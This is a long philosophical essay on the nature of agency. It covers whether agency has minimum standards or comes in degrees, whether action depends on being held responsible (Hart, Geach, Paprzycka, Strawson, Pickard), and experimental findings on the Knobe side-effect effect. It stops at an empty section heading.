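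Pauer-Studer accepts that morality is not part of agency as such, but thinks the categorical imperative is constitutive of the practice of morality. If a chess player moves a pawn sideways by mistake, her opponent corrects her and they play on. If she keeps doing it, he may conclude that she has given up chess, but she is still acting. Similarly, someone who tells a lie breaks a rule of morality without leaving the practice. Someone who rejects the whole idea of living with others on terms they could accept may stop being a *moral* agent, but he is still an agent.

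This explains bad action well, but it means that an immoral person can't be refuted just by pointing out that he acts. Pauer-Studer thinks philosophers shouldn't hope for such a refutation. Instead, she argues that other people's actions affect the immoral person, so he has reason to endorse principles that stop them from using him as a mere instrument. She says this reason is not merely instrumental. If it were, it might have little force for a dictator whose loyal bodyguards already protect him.

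### Must an agent be at least slightly good at it?

Even if morality is not part of agency, an agent might still have to satisfy other norms, such as unity, to some minimum degree. Lindeman calls this general idea the Threshold Commitment and attributes it to Korsgaard and Katsafanas. On this view, a plywood shack is a house because it meets the standards for houses just well enough, and a barely unified person is an agent for the same reason.

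Lindeman points out that many things have norms without having a minimum standard. There are better and worse spouses, but nobody becomes a spouse by being good enough at it. A husband who neglects his wife for years is still her husband. Coleman (2023), in *Threshold Constitutivism and Social Kinds*, argues that this objection fails and stresses that people collectively set the existence conditions of many kinds connected with intentional action. If marriage lacks a minimum standard only because people chose not to set one, we can learn little about agency from the example, unless agency is also a status that people confer.

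Lindeman's next example, which is harder to dismiss, targets Korsgaard's claim that a house with enough cracks crumbles into a heap, so that being bad enough shades into not existing. Lindeman replies that the cracks *cause* the collapse. She imagines a derelict house that is about to fall down when a passing witch raises a wind that holds it up. The house may be too bad to meet any plausible minimum standard, but it is still standing, and it seems to be a very bad house rather than no house. Likewise, severe inner conflict might cause a person to break down until she can no longer act, but that wouldn't show that the conflict had made her less of an agent before then.

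The force of the norms is also a problem. If a building stops being a house once it leaks too much, then the demand that it keep out the rain no longer applies to it, because it has violated that demand so badly. In the same way, an agent who became sufficiently disunified would escape the norms of agency by breaking them.

Lindeman argues that Velleman's account has a minimum standard too, even though it appeals to an aim, and people can aim at something and miss completely. Velleman discusses Freud's story of knocking an inkstand off his desk and realising afterwards that he had wanted a new one, which he expected his sister to buy him. For Velleman, this would have been an action only if Freud's grasp of what he was doing had guided his movement. So an agent needs at least some self-knowledge to aim at self-knowledge.

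Lindeman suggests that constitutivists should look to a thing's history. According to Ruth Millikan, a diseased heart that can't pump blood is still a heart, because hearts were selected for pumping blood. Its history makes it a heart and explains why it is defective. If something similar is true of agents, a person could be subject to the norms of agency without satisfying any of them.

The suggestion solves the problem of bad action, but it fits hearts better than agents. A heart that will never pump again is still a heart, whereas a person who has permanently lost the capacity to act no longer has agency, whatever her history. A creature that came into existence by chance with all of a normal adult's abilities would apparently be able to act, even though it had no relevant history. Perhaps history explains which standards apply to a being, while its present capacities determine whether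 it can act at all.

### Four claims about degrees

People who say that agency comes in degrees might mean any of these:

1. The capacities that agents use vary.
2. Agency itself varies, so one being can be more of an agent than another.
3. There is a threshold, and all who are above it count equally as agents.
4. Agency has several dimensions, and no single ranking combines them.

Everyone can accept that the capacities involved in agency vary, because this doesn't imply that agency itself comes in degrees. On Shepherd's account of control, for example, a great hitter has far more control over hitting home runs than Frankie does, but it doesn't follow that the hitter is more of an agent. Similarly, a slow swimmer is swimming just as truly as a fast one.

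To conclude that agency itself varies, we need the further premise that being an agent just is having these capacities, to whatever degree one has them. Causal theorists can accept a scale as easily as constitutivists. Hu (2020), in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control*, describes the exercise of agency as a continuum from basic voluntary control to actions that merit moral evaluation, and explains all of it by event causation. But a scale of actions doesn't establish that some people are more fully agents than others, since the same woman can scratch her ear and then sign a contract without becoming more of an agent.

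Voting is a familiar example of a threshold. In many countries citizens can vote at eighteen, and wiser citizens don't get extra votes. Lindeman's objections don't exclude a threshold of this kind for agency, because she objects only to making minimal *goodness* a condition of being an agent. The ability to form an intention and carry it out could be a threshold even if people use that ability badly. Still, anyone who proposes a threshold has to explain why a small difference at the line matters so much when large differences above it don't matter at all. The purpose of elections can explain this for voting, but it is less clear what could explain it for agency.

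To see why agency might have no single ranking, imagine two people who each make ten worthwhile plans and ten plans that later turn out to be pointless. Ruth is persistent and Tom is flexible:

| | Worthwhile plans carried out | Pointless plans abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 9 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |
| **Tom** | 4 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |

Carrying out plans and responding to new reasons both seem to belong to agency. To decide which of the two is more of an agent overall, we might add up their scores, giving persistence a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and flexibility the remaining weight:

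> Ruth: 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.6*w*
> Tom: 0.4*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

Ruth ranks higher if *w* is more than 0.5, Tom ranks higher if it is less, and they tie at 0.5. So the ranking depends entirely on the weight. An employer might have good reasons to prefer one of them for a particular job, but those reasons would be about the job. To rank Ruth and Tom as agents, we would need the nature of agency to determine the correct weight, and it is hard to see how it could.

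Adding also assumes that enough of one capacity can make up for a complete lack of the other. Suppose a man carries out every plan he makes, however pointless it has become. With equal weights he scores 0.5, close to Ruth and Tom's 0.6. Yet he seems to lack something that no amount of persistence could replace. Multiplying the two scores instead would give him zero, but it would also put Tom ahead of Ruth, by 0.32 to 0.27, and we would need a reason to prefer multiplying.

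Some comparisons are possible without any of this. If Sara carries out nine of her worthwhile plans and abandons nine of her pointless ones, she does at least as well as Ruth and Tom on both dimensions and better than each of them on at least one. For Ruth and Tom, there may be nothing to say beyond how each does on each dimension. The philosopher Leonard Dung describes the agency of AI systems in this way, with a profile across separate dimensions.

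### Bacteria and kittens

Many creatures don't make plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard causal theory can look too demanding for simple organisms, because it explains agency by desires, beliefs and intentions that represent the world. We can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour equally well by a drive, which needn't represent anything. Pacherie therefore treats elementary agency separately and asks what minimal conditions simple behaviour must meet to count as agency.

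The cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde propose three conditions for agency in *Defining Agency*. The first, individuality, requires an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane. By contrast, a desk, a lamp and some papers make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.

An agent must also be an active source of its exchanges with its environment, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. They considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence also have trouble, because a diver and someone who falls off the same cliff follow nearly the same path through the air. Barandiaran and his colleagues settled on the idea that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each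 other:

> dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
> dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
> Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions governing how they interact. Agent and environment play the same role in the first two equations. In the third, the agent's own state alters some of those conditions during some interval T. When the diver pushes off, her muscles end her contact with the rock and start her fall. The person who slips doesn't bring about this change in the same way.

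The remaining condition is normativity. An agent regulates its exchanges by a norm of its own, and in the simplest cases this norm comes from what the agent needs in order to keep itself going. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis that benefits it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
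| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers concern particular interactions. A kitten is not an agent in being warmed, but it is one when it crawls towards its mother.

The full definition given by Barandiaran and his colleagues also faces the problem of bad action, because it requires the changes that an agent makes to contribute to maintaining some of the processes that constitute it. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a chemical that resembles food, and the chemical kills it. Taken literally, the definition implies that the bacterium was not an agent in this interaction, though they also say that an agent's regulation can fail. They could require only that such changes *usually* help to maintain the agent. Or they could follow Lindeman and say that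 the bacterium swims as it does because swimming that way helped its ancestors.

Barandiaran and his colleagues say that normativity can be stronger or weaker, although the table contains only "yes" and "no". They also describe both gradual growth and qualitative transitions in agency. A bacterium detects whether a concentration is rising or falling, but not its own movement through space. On one account, honeybees find their way back to the hive by restoring an ordered sequence of views. People can think about space and time in symbols, so they can use maps and calendars.

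A bacterium therefore differs from a person in more than its degree of agency. It has no plans, so it can't be scored on how well it abandons pointless ones. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) treats agency as organised autonomy in purposeful systems from protocells to humans. This may be a good reason to use the word "agency" for all of them, but it doesn't give us a single scale for comparing them.

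### Ranking people

Berdini thinks that a theory of human agency has to treat agency as coming in degrees, and she also claims that agency is relational and depends on context. Her argument draws on disorders of agency, such as those of the patients Hanna Pickard writes about. In *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* she argues that people with such disorders may do things that lack the consistency, reflection and unity Korsgaard requires, even though their agency doesn't fade. Since Korsgaard already accepts that agency comes in degrees, Berdini suggests that Korsgaard should develop this part of her view much further.

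These cases count against measuring agency by unity. It is less clear that they support measuring it by anything else, because someone who believes in a threshold for agency could also say that the person's agency hasn't faded. Defenders of a scalar account still have to specify which capacities matter and whether a being needs some minimum of them to be an agent at all.

Applying a graded account of agency to people carries a moral risk. If someone's choices deserve respect in proportion to how much of an agent she is, a low ranking becomes a reason to overrule her. People with mental illnesses, addictions or intellectual disabilities are among the most likely to rank low, and others already overrule their choices easily. The people who design the ranking may also favour their own strengths. A philosopher, for example, might give a lot of weight to reflection and very little to looking after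 a sick relative every day for years.

A threshold protects everyone above it from being ranked, but those below it lose their equal standing altogether. Separating moral status from agency seems safer. A newborn can't plan or deliberate, but her pain matters as much as anyone's. Differences in agency could then affect what we can fairly expect of people without affecting how much they matter.

Even when we ask what to expect of someone, we rarely need to rank their agency overall. If a man's illness makes it hard for him to keep to a plan, that may excuse him for missing an appointment, and he might be glad of a reminder. But this difficulty doesn't show that he can't decide whether to have an operation.

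## Does being an agent depend on being held responsible?

We normally think a person is responsible for something because she did it. Some philosophers reverse this order, arguing that something counts as her action because others can hold her responsible for it.

### Hart and the man with the hammer

The boldest version of this idea is in the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's essay "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949). Hart claimed that we use sentences such as "He did it" mainly to admit liability, make accusations or ascribe responsibility, rather than to describe what happened. On this view, someone who says "Smith hit her" is more like a judge giving a verdict than a witness reporting what she saw.

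Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, reconstructs Hart's argument. Suppose we see Smith's hand strike a woman, and we say that he hit her. We then learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, or that she was about to attack him with a hammer. Hart thought we would now refuse to say "He did it" without qualification, even though Smith's hand did strike her. He inferred that when we first said Smith hit her, we were not merely describing what we saw.

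Hart took this pattern from the law. In English law, a valid contract requires at least two parties, an offer and an acceptance, among other things. But an agreement can meet all these conditions and still fail, for example because one party deceived the other, so a law student must also learn what can follow "unless". Hart called such concepts defeasible and thought that action was one of them. If he was right, it is a mistake to look for a mental element that all actions share.

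Hart's examples don't all support this conclusion. If Smith struck the woman by accident, he didn't hit her intentionally, and a causal theorist can explain this by saying that no intention to hit her caused his hand to move. But if he hit her in self-defence, he still hit her intentionally, and his justification only removes the blame. Hart's list therefore mixes facts about whether Smith acted intentionally with facts about whether we should condemn him.

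Many critics also complained that hitting a woman is an unusual example of an action because the act looks wrong. Peter Geach pointed out that when we say what someone did, we don't generally take a legal or moral attitude towards them. If you mention that your neighbour watered her tomatoes, you aren't accusing her of anything.

Hart conceded that verbs of action also have an important descriptive use, especially in the present and future tenses. But dividing the uses by tense is awkward. "She is crossing the road" would describe an action, while "She crossed the road", said a minute later, would ascribe responsibility for it, though both sentences seem to be about the same thing.

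### "If he did it"

Geach's main objection, from articles he published in 1960 and 1965, is about logic. Applied to Hart, it works like this. Suppose a detective reasons:

> If Smith hit her, there is blood on his glove.
> Smith hit her.
> So there is blood on his glove.

In the first line, the detective doesn't ascribe anything to Smith, and she may even think he is innocent. But her argument is valid only if "Smith hit her" means the same in both lines. So the meaning of those words can't consist in the act of ascribing responsibility, which she performs only in the second line. Geach used the same argument against philosophers who explained the word "bad" by the act of condemning, and John Searle raised a similar objection at about the same time.

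Hart accepted the criticism. When he collected his essays in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he left this one out and cited Geach's article as one of his reasons. In an interview twenty years later, he said parts of the essay were useful and true but that it contained "a central mistake".

Duarte d'Almeida thinks Hart conceded too much. Geach's argument works against people who explain what a sentence means by what speakers do when they utter it. But Hart's main argument was about defeasibility, and he made the same argument about contracts without claiming that lawyers perform a special act whenever they use the word "contract". The concept of a contract may be defeasible even though the detective can say "if there was a contract" as easily as "if Smith hit her".

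This seems right, but it leaves a weaker claim than the one that made Hart's essay famous. Action could be a defeasible concept without having anything to do with responsibility, since the conditions that follow "unless" can be facts about nerves and muscles rather than facts about blame.

Geach's argument also leaves room for a different responsibility-based account, because it concerns what "Smith hit her" means and doesn't settle what makes it true. "Smith is in debt" describes Smith, and it keeps its meaning after "if", but it is true only because he owes somebody something. Similarly, a philosopher could accept that "Smith hit her" describes Smith, but argue that it describes him as someone others can hold responsible.

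### What an event is and how it came about

Several philosophers have tried to rebuild Hart's theory. Stoecker (2007) reexamines it in *Action and Responsibility*. Duarte d'Almeida lists him both among the critics of Hart's main example and among those who have developed accounts like Hart's.

Sneddon's *Action and Responsibility* defends a revised version of Hart's view. It separates two questions that causal theorists usually answer together: what makes an event an action, and how actions come about. These questions can have different answers. A banknote and a perfect forgery might come off the same press on the same night, but only the banknote is money, because a central bank backs it. Similarly, Sneddon thinks that our practices of holding each other morally responsible are at least part of what makes some events actions.

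A causal theorist can ask what makes it right to hold someone responsible. If the answer is that the person's intentions caused their movements, then responsibility adds nothing to the causal theory. In *Action and Responsibility*, a 2007 review of Sneddon's book, Banner explains that Sneddon tries to block this objection with Canadian legal cases in which public norms can replace private mental causes as the test of responsibility. For example, a court might ask what a reasonable driver would have noticed rather than what this driver noticed. Banner finds Sneddon's criticisms of other theories more convincing than Sneddon's own theory.

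That verdict seems fair. If a driver runs a red light that he should have seen, a court can hold him responsible for the crash whatever was going on in his mind. This shows that people are responsible for more than what they do intentionally, but not that his pressing the accelerator was an action because of anything a court might decide. It is hard to believe that a change in the law on careless driving could change whether he pressed the accelerator.

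Sneddon requires only that it be possible to attribute responsibility for an event, so a woman who chops wood alone in a forest still acts. Her action therefore depends at most on there being a practice of holding people responsible that could apply to her, even if nobody actually holds her responsible. It may depend only on her being the kind of creature such a practice could apply to.

### Expectations that nobody has

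In *Social Anatomy of Action* (1997), Katarzyna Paprzycka (now Paprzycka-Hausman) replaces moral responsibility with responsibility for a task, such as locking up at night. She explains this kind of responsibility in terms of normative expectations. You have a normative expectation when you expect something *of* someone, as when you expect a guest to take off his shoes. This differs from merely predicting that he will.

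Davidson requires an action to be intentional under some description, whereas Paprzycka requires only that, under some description, it would be reasonable to expect the action of the agent. An obvious problem is that people do many things that nobody expects of them. For example, a woman waiting for a bus might twirl a strand of hair around her finger, although no one asked her to and no one would have minded if she hadn't.

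Paprzycka can reply that an expectation may be reasonable even if nobody has it. She also calls an expectation reasonable if meeting it is within the person's power, even if the expectation is unfair. In this sense, it is reasonable to expect your neighbour to mow your lawn. To test what is within someone's power, she imagines that the person is cooperative and relaxed, with no other aims or expectations in play. Roughly, such a person would twirl her hair if we expected her to, and would leave it alone if we expected that instead. Her hiccups don't depend on our expectations in this way, so twirling her hair is an action and hiccuping is not.

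The account also gives a plausible answer about the frightened climber. His terror would open his hand whether we expected him to let go or to hold on, so it isn't reasonable to expect either of him. Like Hart, Paprzycka considers what can prevent something from being an action. In *Practical responsibility*, Paprzycka-Hausman traces this strategy to Aristotle's account of voluntary action, which set aside cases where an external force moves a person.

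*O intencjonalności działań i zaniechań, czyli o społecznej naturze sprawstwa* (Paprzycka 2016) also argues that some actions don't seem to carry out any intention. People do many things automatically, out of habit or by mistake. Someone who has moved to a new office might turn right at the lights without thinking and drive to the old one. She didn't intend to go there, but driving there is still something she did, and it would have been reasonable to expect her to turn left. A causal theorist can reply that she intended to drive to work, and that her turning right was intentional under a different description. But this reply doesn't obviously fit every slip.

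These are real advantages, but they may come from something other than expectations. Paprzycka's test resembles Shepherd's test for control, except that it varies what someone expects of the agent. An individualist can therefore say that the woman's control of her fingers makes it reasonable to expect her to twirl her hair, and also explains why twirling it is an action. Even the last person alive could pass the test, since it depends only on what she would do if someone were there to expect it. Her action doesn't constitutively depend on other people, although we use the idea of other people to describe it.

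Animals are also difficult for this account. It may be reasonable to expect a trained dog to sit, so on this account the dog acts when it sits. But a wild cat stalking a bird takes no notice of what anyone expects, and it seems to be acting just as much as the dog. We would learn little by asking what the cat would do if it were cooperative, because a cooperative wild cat is so unlike a real one.

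#### Doing something for a reason

Paprzycka also has to answer Davidson's argument that the reasons people act on must be causes. She proposes that these reasons are criteria of selection. One way to understand this is by analogy with a magazine that prints only short poems. The editor's rule explains why all the poems in it are short, but it didn't cause any of the poets to write. Similarly, a reason might explain why a person does one thing and not another without causing her to act.

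This is a clever alternative, but the editor's rule explains the magazine's contents only because the editor applies it, and applying it looks like a causal process. If Larry goes to the barber for a haircut and not for cream soda, something about him must make the haircut criterion the one he applied. Davidson would say that it was the one that made a causal difference.

Paprzycka adds that the criterion need not be the agent's own. A man might pass the salt simply because the woman next to him wants it. It isn't obvious that he needs a desire of his own as well as noticing what she wants. An individualist will insist that he must also want to be helpful or to avoid seeming rude, and may be right. But the example concerns how other people figure in explanations of particular actions, and it leaves open whether he could act if nobody else were there.

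#### The boy on the sofa

Omissions give Paprzycka a stronger case. Antoś is lying on the sofa when it is time to leave for school. He knows he ought to go and that he can, but he stays where he is. Paprzycka thinks he intentionally omits to go to school, and that he doesn't need any extra mental push to do so, because he only has to keep lying there. On her account, someone intentionally omits to do something if he ought to do it, could do it, doesn't do it, and is aware of all this.

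Randolph Clarke objected that awareness, even together with a desire, isn't enough for an intentional omission. You are aware that you aren't jumping out of the window, and you want not to jump, but it would be odd to say you are intentionally omitting to jump. Clarke concluded that an intentional omission requires an intention, which supplies a kind of commitment. Paprzycka replies that the commitment comes from the requirement that the person *ought* to do the thing. Nobody should expect you to jump out of the window, so staying inside isn't an omission.

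If this is right, a norm is part of what an omission is. Without any expectation that Antoś go to school, he would merely not be going. Paprzycka uses the same idea to explain some puzzling judgments about side effects. But the norm needn't come from another person, since a woman who has resolved to run every morning can omit to run. It also doesn't follow that actions depend on norms in the same way. There are endless things Antoś isn't doing, and we need a norm to pick out which of them are omissions, but we don't seem to need one to pick out his getting up and walking to the door.

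### Resentment and its effects

P. F. Strawson's lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) changed how philosophers think about responsibility. He began with the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will normally resent it only in the second case.

Strawson distinguished two kinds of reason to stop resenting someone who stepped on your hand. You might learn that he didn't see it, in which case you still treat him as someone you could resent. Or you might learn that he is a small child or seriously deranged, and then you might take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see him as someone to manage, treat or train.

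Many philosophers read Strawson as holding that being responsible is just being a fitting target of such attitudes. In *Responsibility*, Björnsson finds it plausible that to be responsible is to meet the general preconditions for others to fittingly hold one responsible. He discusses Cheshire Calhoun, who thinks philosophers have focused too much on blame and should also consider our basic trust that others will do what we may expect of them.

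However we fill in the details, this is an account of responsibility, not of action. A small child who treads on your hand may do it on purpose, to see what you will do. You don't resent him as you would an adult, but he still acts. Even responsibility, on this account, depends on whether resentment would be fitting, not on how others actually treat the person. If a whole village agreed to treat a woman as beneath resentment, she would still be a fitting target for it when she wronged someone.

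Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit give a larger role to how people are actually treated. They argue that holding people responsible helps to make them responsible. Suppose a couple leave their sixteen-year-old son in charge of the house for a weekend and tell him that they are relying on him. He may not yet be very reliable, but he is more likely to think about what he is doing because they address him as someone who can look after a house and because he will have to explain himself on Sunday night.

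Much of this is plainly causal. The parents' trust helps produce an ability that their son will keep when he lives alone. McGeer and Pettit also think that adults remain sensitive to what others would say to them, and that this sensitivity helps keep them responsive to reasons. But a person may need continuing support without that support being part of what she is, as when someone can stay sober only while her sister might telephone.

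The dependence is constitutive only if the ability belongs to the person together with her audience, which may be a reasonable way to describe some abilities. But without her sister, the woman would lose her ability to act on her better judgement, and if she drank, she would still open the bottle intentionally.

The son must also already be an agent for his parents' trust to make him more responsible. He has to understand what they are asking and be able to act on it. The boiler can do neither, so telling it that they were relying on it would have no effect.

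### Responsibility without blame

The philosopher Hanna Pickard worked as a clinician in a therapeutic community for people with personality disorders. These disorders are long-standing ways of thinking, feeling and relating to others that cause people distress or make their lives harder. Berdini recounts that members sometimes harmed themselves, threatened others or withdrew without explanation, leaving other people to do their share of the work.

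The staff assumed that patients had some choice and control over this behaviour. They asked patients to take responsibility for it and sometimes imposed consequences, but tried not to blame them. Pickard calls this responsibility without blame. By blame she means affective blame, which includes a hostile emotion and the sense of being entitled to it. The staff could still judge that someone had done wrong, which she treats as a separate, detached kind of blame.

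Patients often didn't fully know why they behaved as they did or how their behavior affected others. They also had incomplete control over it, but Pickard observed that they regularly used the control they had when they had an incentive and really wanted to. She thinks affective blame would have made it harder for them to change.

This is evidence against a close link between responsibility and resentment. The staff addressed patients as people who could answer for what they did, so they did not take Strawson's objective attitude. Yet they held back the reactions that are supposed to go with treating people this way. It also fits McGeer and Pettit's claim, since expecting people to exercise control seems to have helped them to do so. But it illustrates causal rather than constitutive dependence, and it comes from one clinician's account of a setting in which patients received a great deal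 of other help.

There is also some evidence from a controlled trial by Steve Pearce and colleagues (*British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2017). They randomly assigned 70 people with personality disorder either to a democratic therapeutic community, in which members share in running the group, or to usual treatment. The main outcome was days spent in psychiatric hospital, which were few in both groups, and the trial found no difference between them. After two years, though, people assigned to the community did better on measures of aggression towards themselves and others and were more satisfied with their care.

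The trial was small, and its clearest benefits were on secondary outcomes. It also tested a whole treatment, including group therapy, shared chores and the company of other patients. To test Pickard's idea on its own, researchers would have to compare two communities that differed only in whether the staff blamed people. Even then, they would learn only what helps people control their behaviour, not what makes someone an agent.

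Drawing on Pickard's work, Berdini argues that treating someone as an agent means treating her as answerable for her actions, but not necessarily blaming her morally. Treating her as answerable presupposes that she knows what she is doing and has some choice and control.

The part of this conclusion about blame is well supported, since the patients clearly acted and the staff clearly treated them as agents. But Pickard's work doesn't show that agency requires answerability. To show that, we would need evidence of people who stopped being agents, or never became agents, because nobody asked them to answer for what they did. Many patients had presumably met people who dismissed them as hopeless or only tried to contain them, yet they went on acting, as Berdini herself accepts.

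### Which comes first?

Philosophers who explain action by responsibility also face a charge of circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* begins by asking what power responsible agents exercise over their actions. It takes the actions for granted and looks for what makes people responsible for them. If we explain Smith's responsibility by saying that he hit the woman, we can't also explain his hitting her by saying that he was responsible.

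Hart said that to call something an action is to ascribe responsibility. Some critics thought this was circular, because if the responsibility is for an action, the account assumes the idea it is meant to explain. *Social Anatomy of Action* describes the priority of action over responsibility as the fundamental problem for Hart.

Hart could answer that people are responsible for events, such as the blow to the woman's face. This avoids the word "action", but Smith can also be responsible for events that aren't his actions. If his dog bites the woman, he may have to compensate her. Hart would need to say which kind of responsibility makes an event an action, and the natural answer is the kind people have for their actions.

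Paprzycka takes more care to avoid circularity. Her account would also be circular if only your *action* of raising your arm could meet the expectation that you raise it. So she starts with a looser, preliminary sense of meeting an expectation, in which even a spasm that lifts your arm counts. She then excludes spasms by asking what it is reasonable to expect of you. This seems to avoid the circularity, but only because the answer depends on what you can do, not on whether anyone may blame you or demand your reasons.

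One could also accept the circle and say that action and responsibility are equally basic, and that we can't understand either without the other. Hornsby says something similar about action and the capacity to act. This might be true of the concepts adults use to talk about one another. It is much less plausible for the small child who treads on your hand to see what you will do, since he already acts at an age when no one can reasonably hold him responsible.

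Berdini's claim faces a similar problem. If treating a patient as answerable presupposes that she has some choice and control, the staff are right to do so only if she already has them. If she has too little, their expectations may help her gain more, but what she gains is still control over what she does. Berdini also defends the stronger claim that agency is partly constituted by a person's place among other people and the quality of her relationships with them. She needs an argument for this that doesn't start from the practice of holding people responsible.

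## What do experiments show about how people attribute intentional action?

When Hart claimed that people say "He did it" mainly to ascribe responsibility, he relied on his own sense of how people talk. More recently, philosophers and psychologists have given people short stories and asked them whether a character did something intentionally.

### The chairman

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories, chosen at random. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same, except that the programme helps the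 environment.

Knobe asked participants whether the chairman had intentionally harmed (or helped) the environment. In the harm story, 82% said yes, compared with 23% in the help story.

Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who sends his squad to the top of a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. In one version, the order moves them into the enemy's line of fire, and 77% said he put them there intentionally. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire, and 30% said he did that intentionally.

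Knobe had predicted this difference, but it contradicted his earlier work. In 1997 he and Bertram Malle had concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. Alfred Mele had argued in 2001 that nobody brings about a side effect intentionally. He withdrew this claim after reading an early version of Knobe's paper.

The results are also awkward for a causal theorist. The chairman seems to have the same attitudes in both stories, and those attitudes cause him to start the programme in the same way. If people considered only the attitudes and how they cause the action, they would give the same answer both times.

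### Does the effect hold up?

Knobe's finding has replicated well, unlike many well-known findings in psychology. Twenty research teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy and replicated about 70% of them. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists Knobe's study as one of the successes. It also lists a successful replication in *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), where the difference between the two stories was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original.

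The best estimate for a whole population comes from Germany, where Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, presented the chairman's case to a random sample of 2,295 people. In the harm story, 90.5% said he acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help story. The gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, but still very large.

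At least one paper, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, reports not finding Knobe's pattern in any of sixteen new stories, each read by 26 Iranian students (416 in total). Twenty-six people per story would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the German one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new stories may have affected readers differently, or the Persian word for "intentionally" may differ slightly in meaning from the English one.

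### Four explanations

Knobe's participants also rated how much blame or praise the character deserved, from 0 to 6. Across both experiments, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and participants who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional (r = 0.53). So people may want to blame the chairman and exaggerate how intentional the harm was to justify blaming him.

The German data show the same correlation. People who thought the chairman harmed the environment intentionally gave him 5.3 out of 6 for blame, while those who didn't gave him 3.7. But this would also happen if people first judged the harm intentional and then blamed him more for it. One exploratory finding, which still needs confirming, counts against the distortion view. Among people in managerial jobs, the gap between the two stories was about 11 points wider than among others, yet the two groups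 didn't differ significantly in how much they blamed or praised him.

Cases in which nobody has done anything blameworthy are more of a problem. *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008) describes a man who orders the largest smoothie in a shop. In one version he learns that it now costs a dollar more, and in the other that it comes in a free commemorative cup. Either way, he says he doesn't care. Of those who read the first version, 95% said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but only 45% of those who read the second said he got the cup intentionally. Arguably, though, paying is his means of getting the drink and not a side effect, which would make the case less comparable to the chairman's.

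Knobe came to think that evaluation is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action, so people who judge the two stories differently aren't mistaken. The smoothie case suggests that the evaluation needn't be moral. But another of Knobe's experiments, published in 2007, suggests that badness alone doesn't explain which side effects people count as intentional. In it, the head of a company in Nazi Germany makes a change purely for profit, knowing that it will violate a law designed to identify people for the concentration camps. About four in five participants said that he violated the law intentionally. When the change happened to comply with the law, only about three in ten said that he complied intentionally. Presumably participants thought that breaking this law was good.

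This fits the explanation that people track norm violation. In *Norms and the Knobe effect*, Holton (2011) connects the asymmetry to a difference between breaking a norm and following one. If you knowingly break a norm, you break it intentionally. But to follow a norm intentionally, you must be guided by it, not just know that you are complying. The chairman knowingly breaks a norm against harming the environment, but he isn't guided by a norm in favour of helping it.

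Holton's account explains the Nazi law and chairman cases well, but it explains the smoothie case less well because paying an extra dollar breaks no obvious norm. People are also more willing to say that an agent *knew* about a side effect when it violates a norm. A meta-analysis by Maćkiewicz found this effect to be robust, though its size depends on the type of norm. If norms influence judgments about knowledge and intention in much the same way, the chairman case may not reveal anything special about the concept of intentional action.

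The remaining explanation, that the chairman's attitudes differ between the two stories, fits causal theories best. Most people would hesitate before harming the environment, so someone who goes ahead without hesitating shows a callousness that someone who happens to help does not. According to Oda, in *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?*, one possible function of attributing intentionality is to help predict what someone will do. If so, people would have good reason to notice callousness, since a chairman who doesn't mind causing harm may well cause more of it.

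*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) provides some evidence that people infer desires from knowledge. In its story, a character called Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. People agreed more that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute it if the story said that Jarvis knew about the pollution. But their average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that they call harm intentional without thinking that the agent wanted it. Perhaps they infer a weaker attitude, such as willingness to accept the harm.

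These findings assume that people mean what they say, but someone who answers "No" when asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally may seem to be excusing him. In 2010 Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle let participants choose between several descriptions of what he did, and participants rarely chose "intentionally" when they could say "knowingly" instead. In 2021 Lindauer and Southwood claimed to have cancelled the effect by removing the pressure to condemn him. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler ran three studies in response and concluded in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that it had not been.

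Blame doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because the effect also appears when people have nobody to blame. It is harder to choose between the other explanations, which may all be partly right. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues think the variation they found between groups makes it almost certain that there is no single true explanation.

### A robot, a company and a bank robbery

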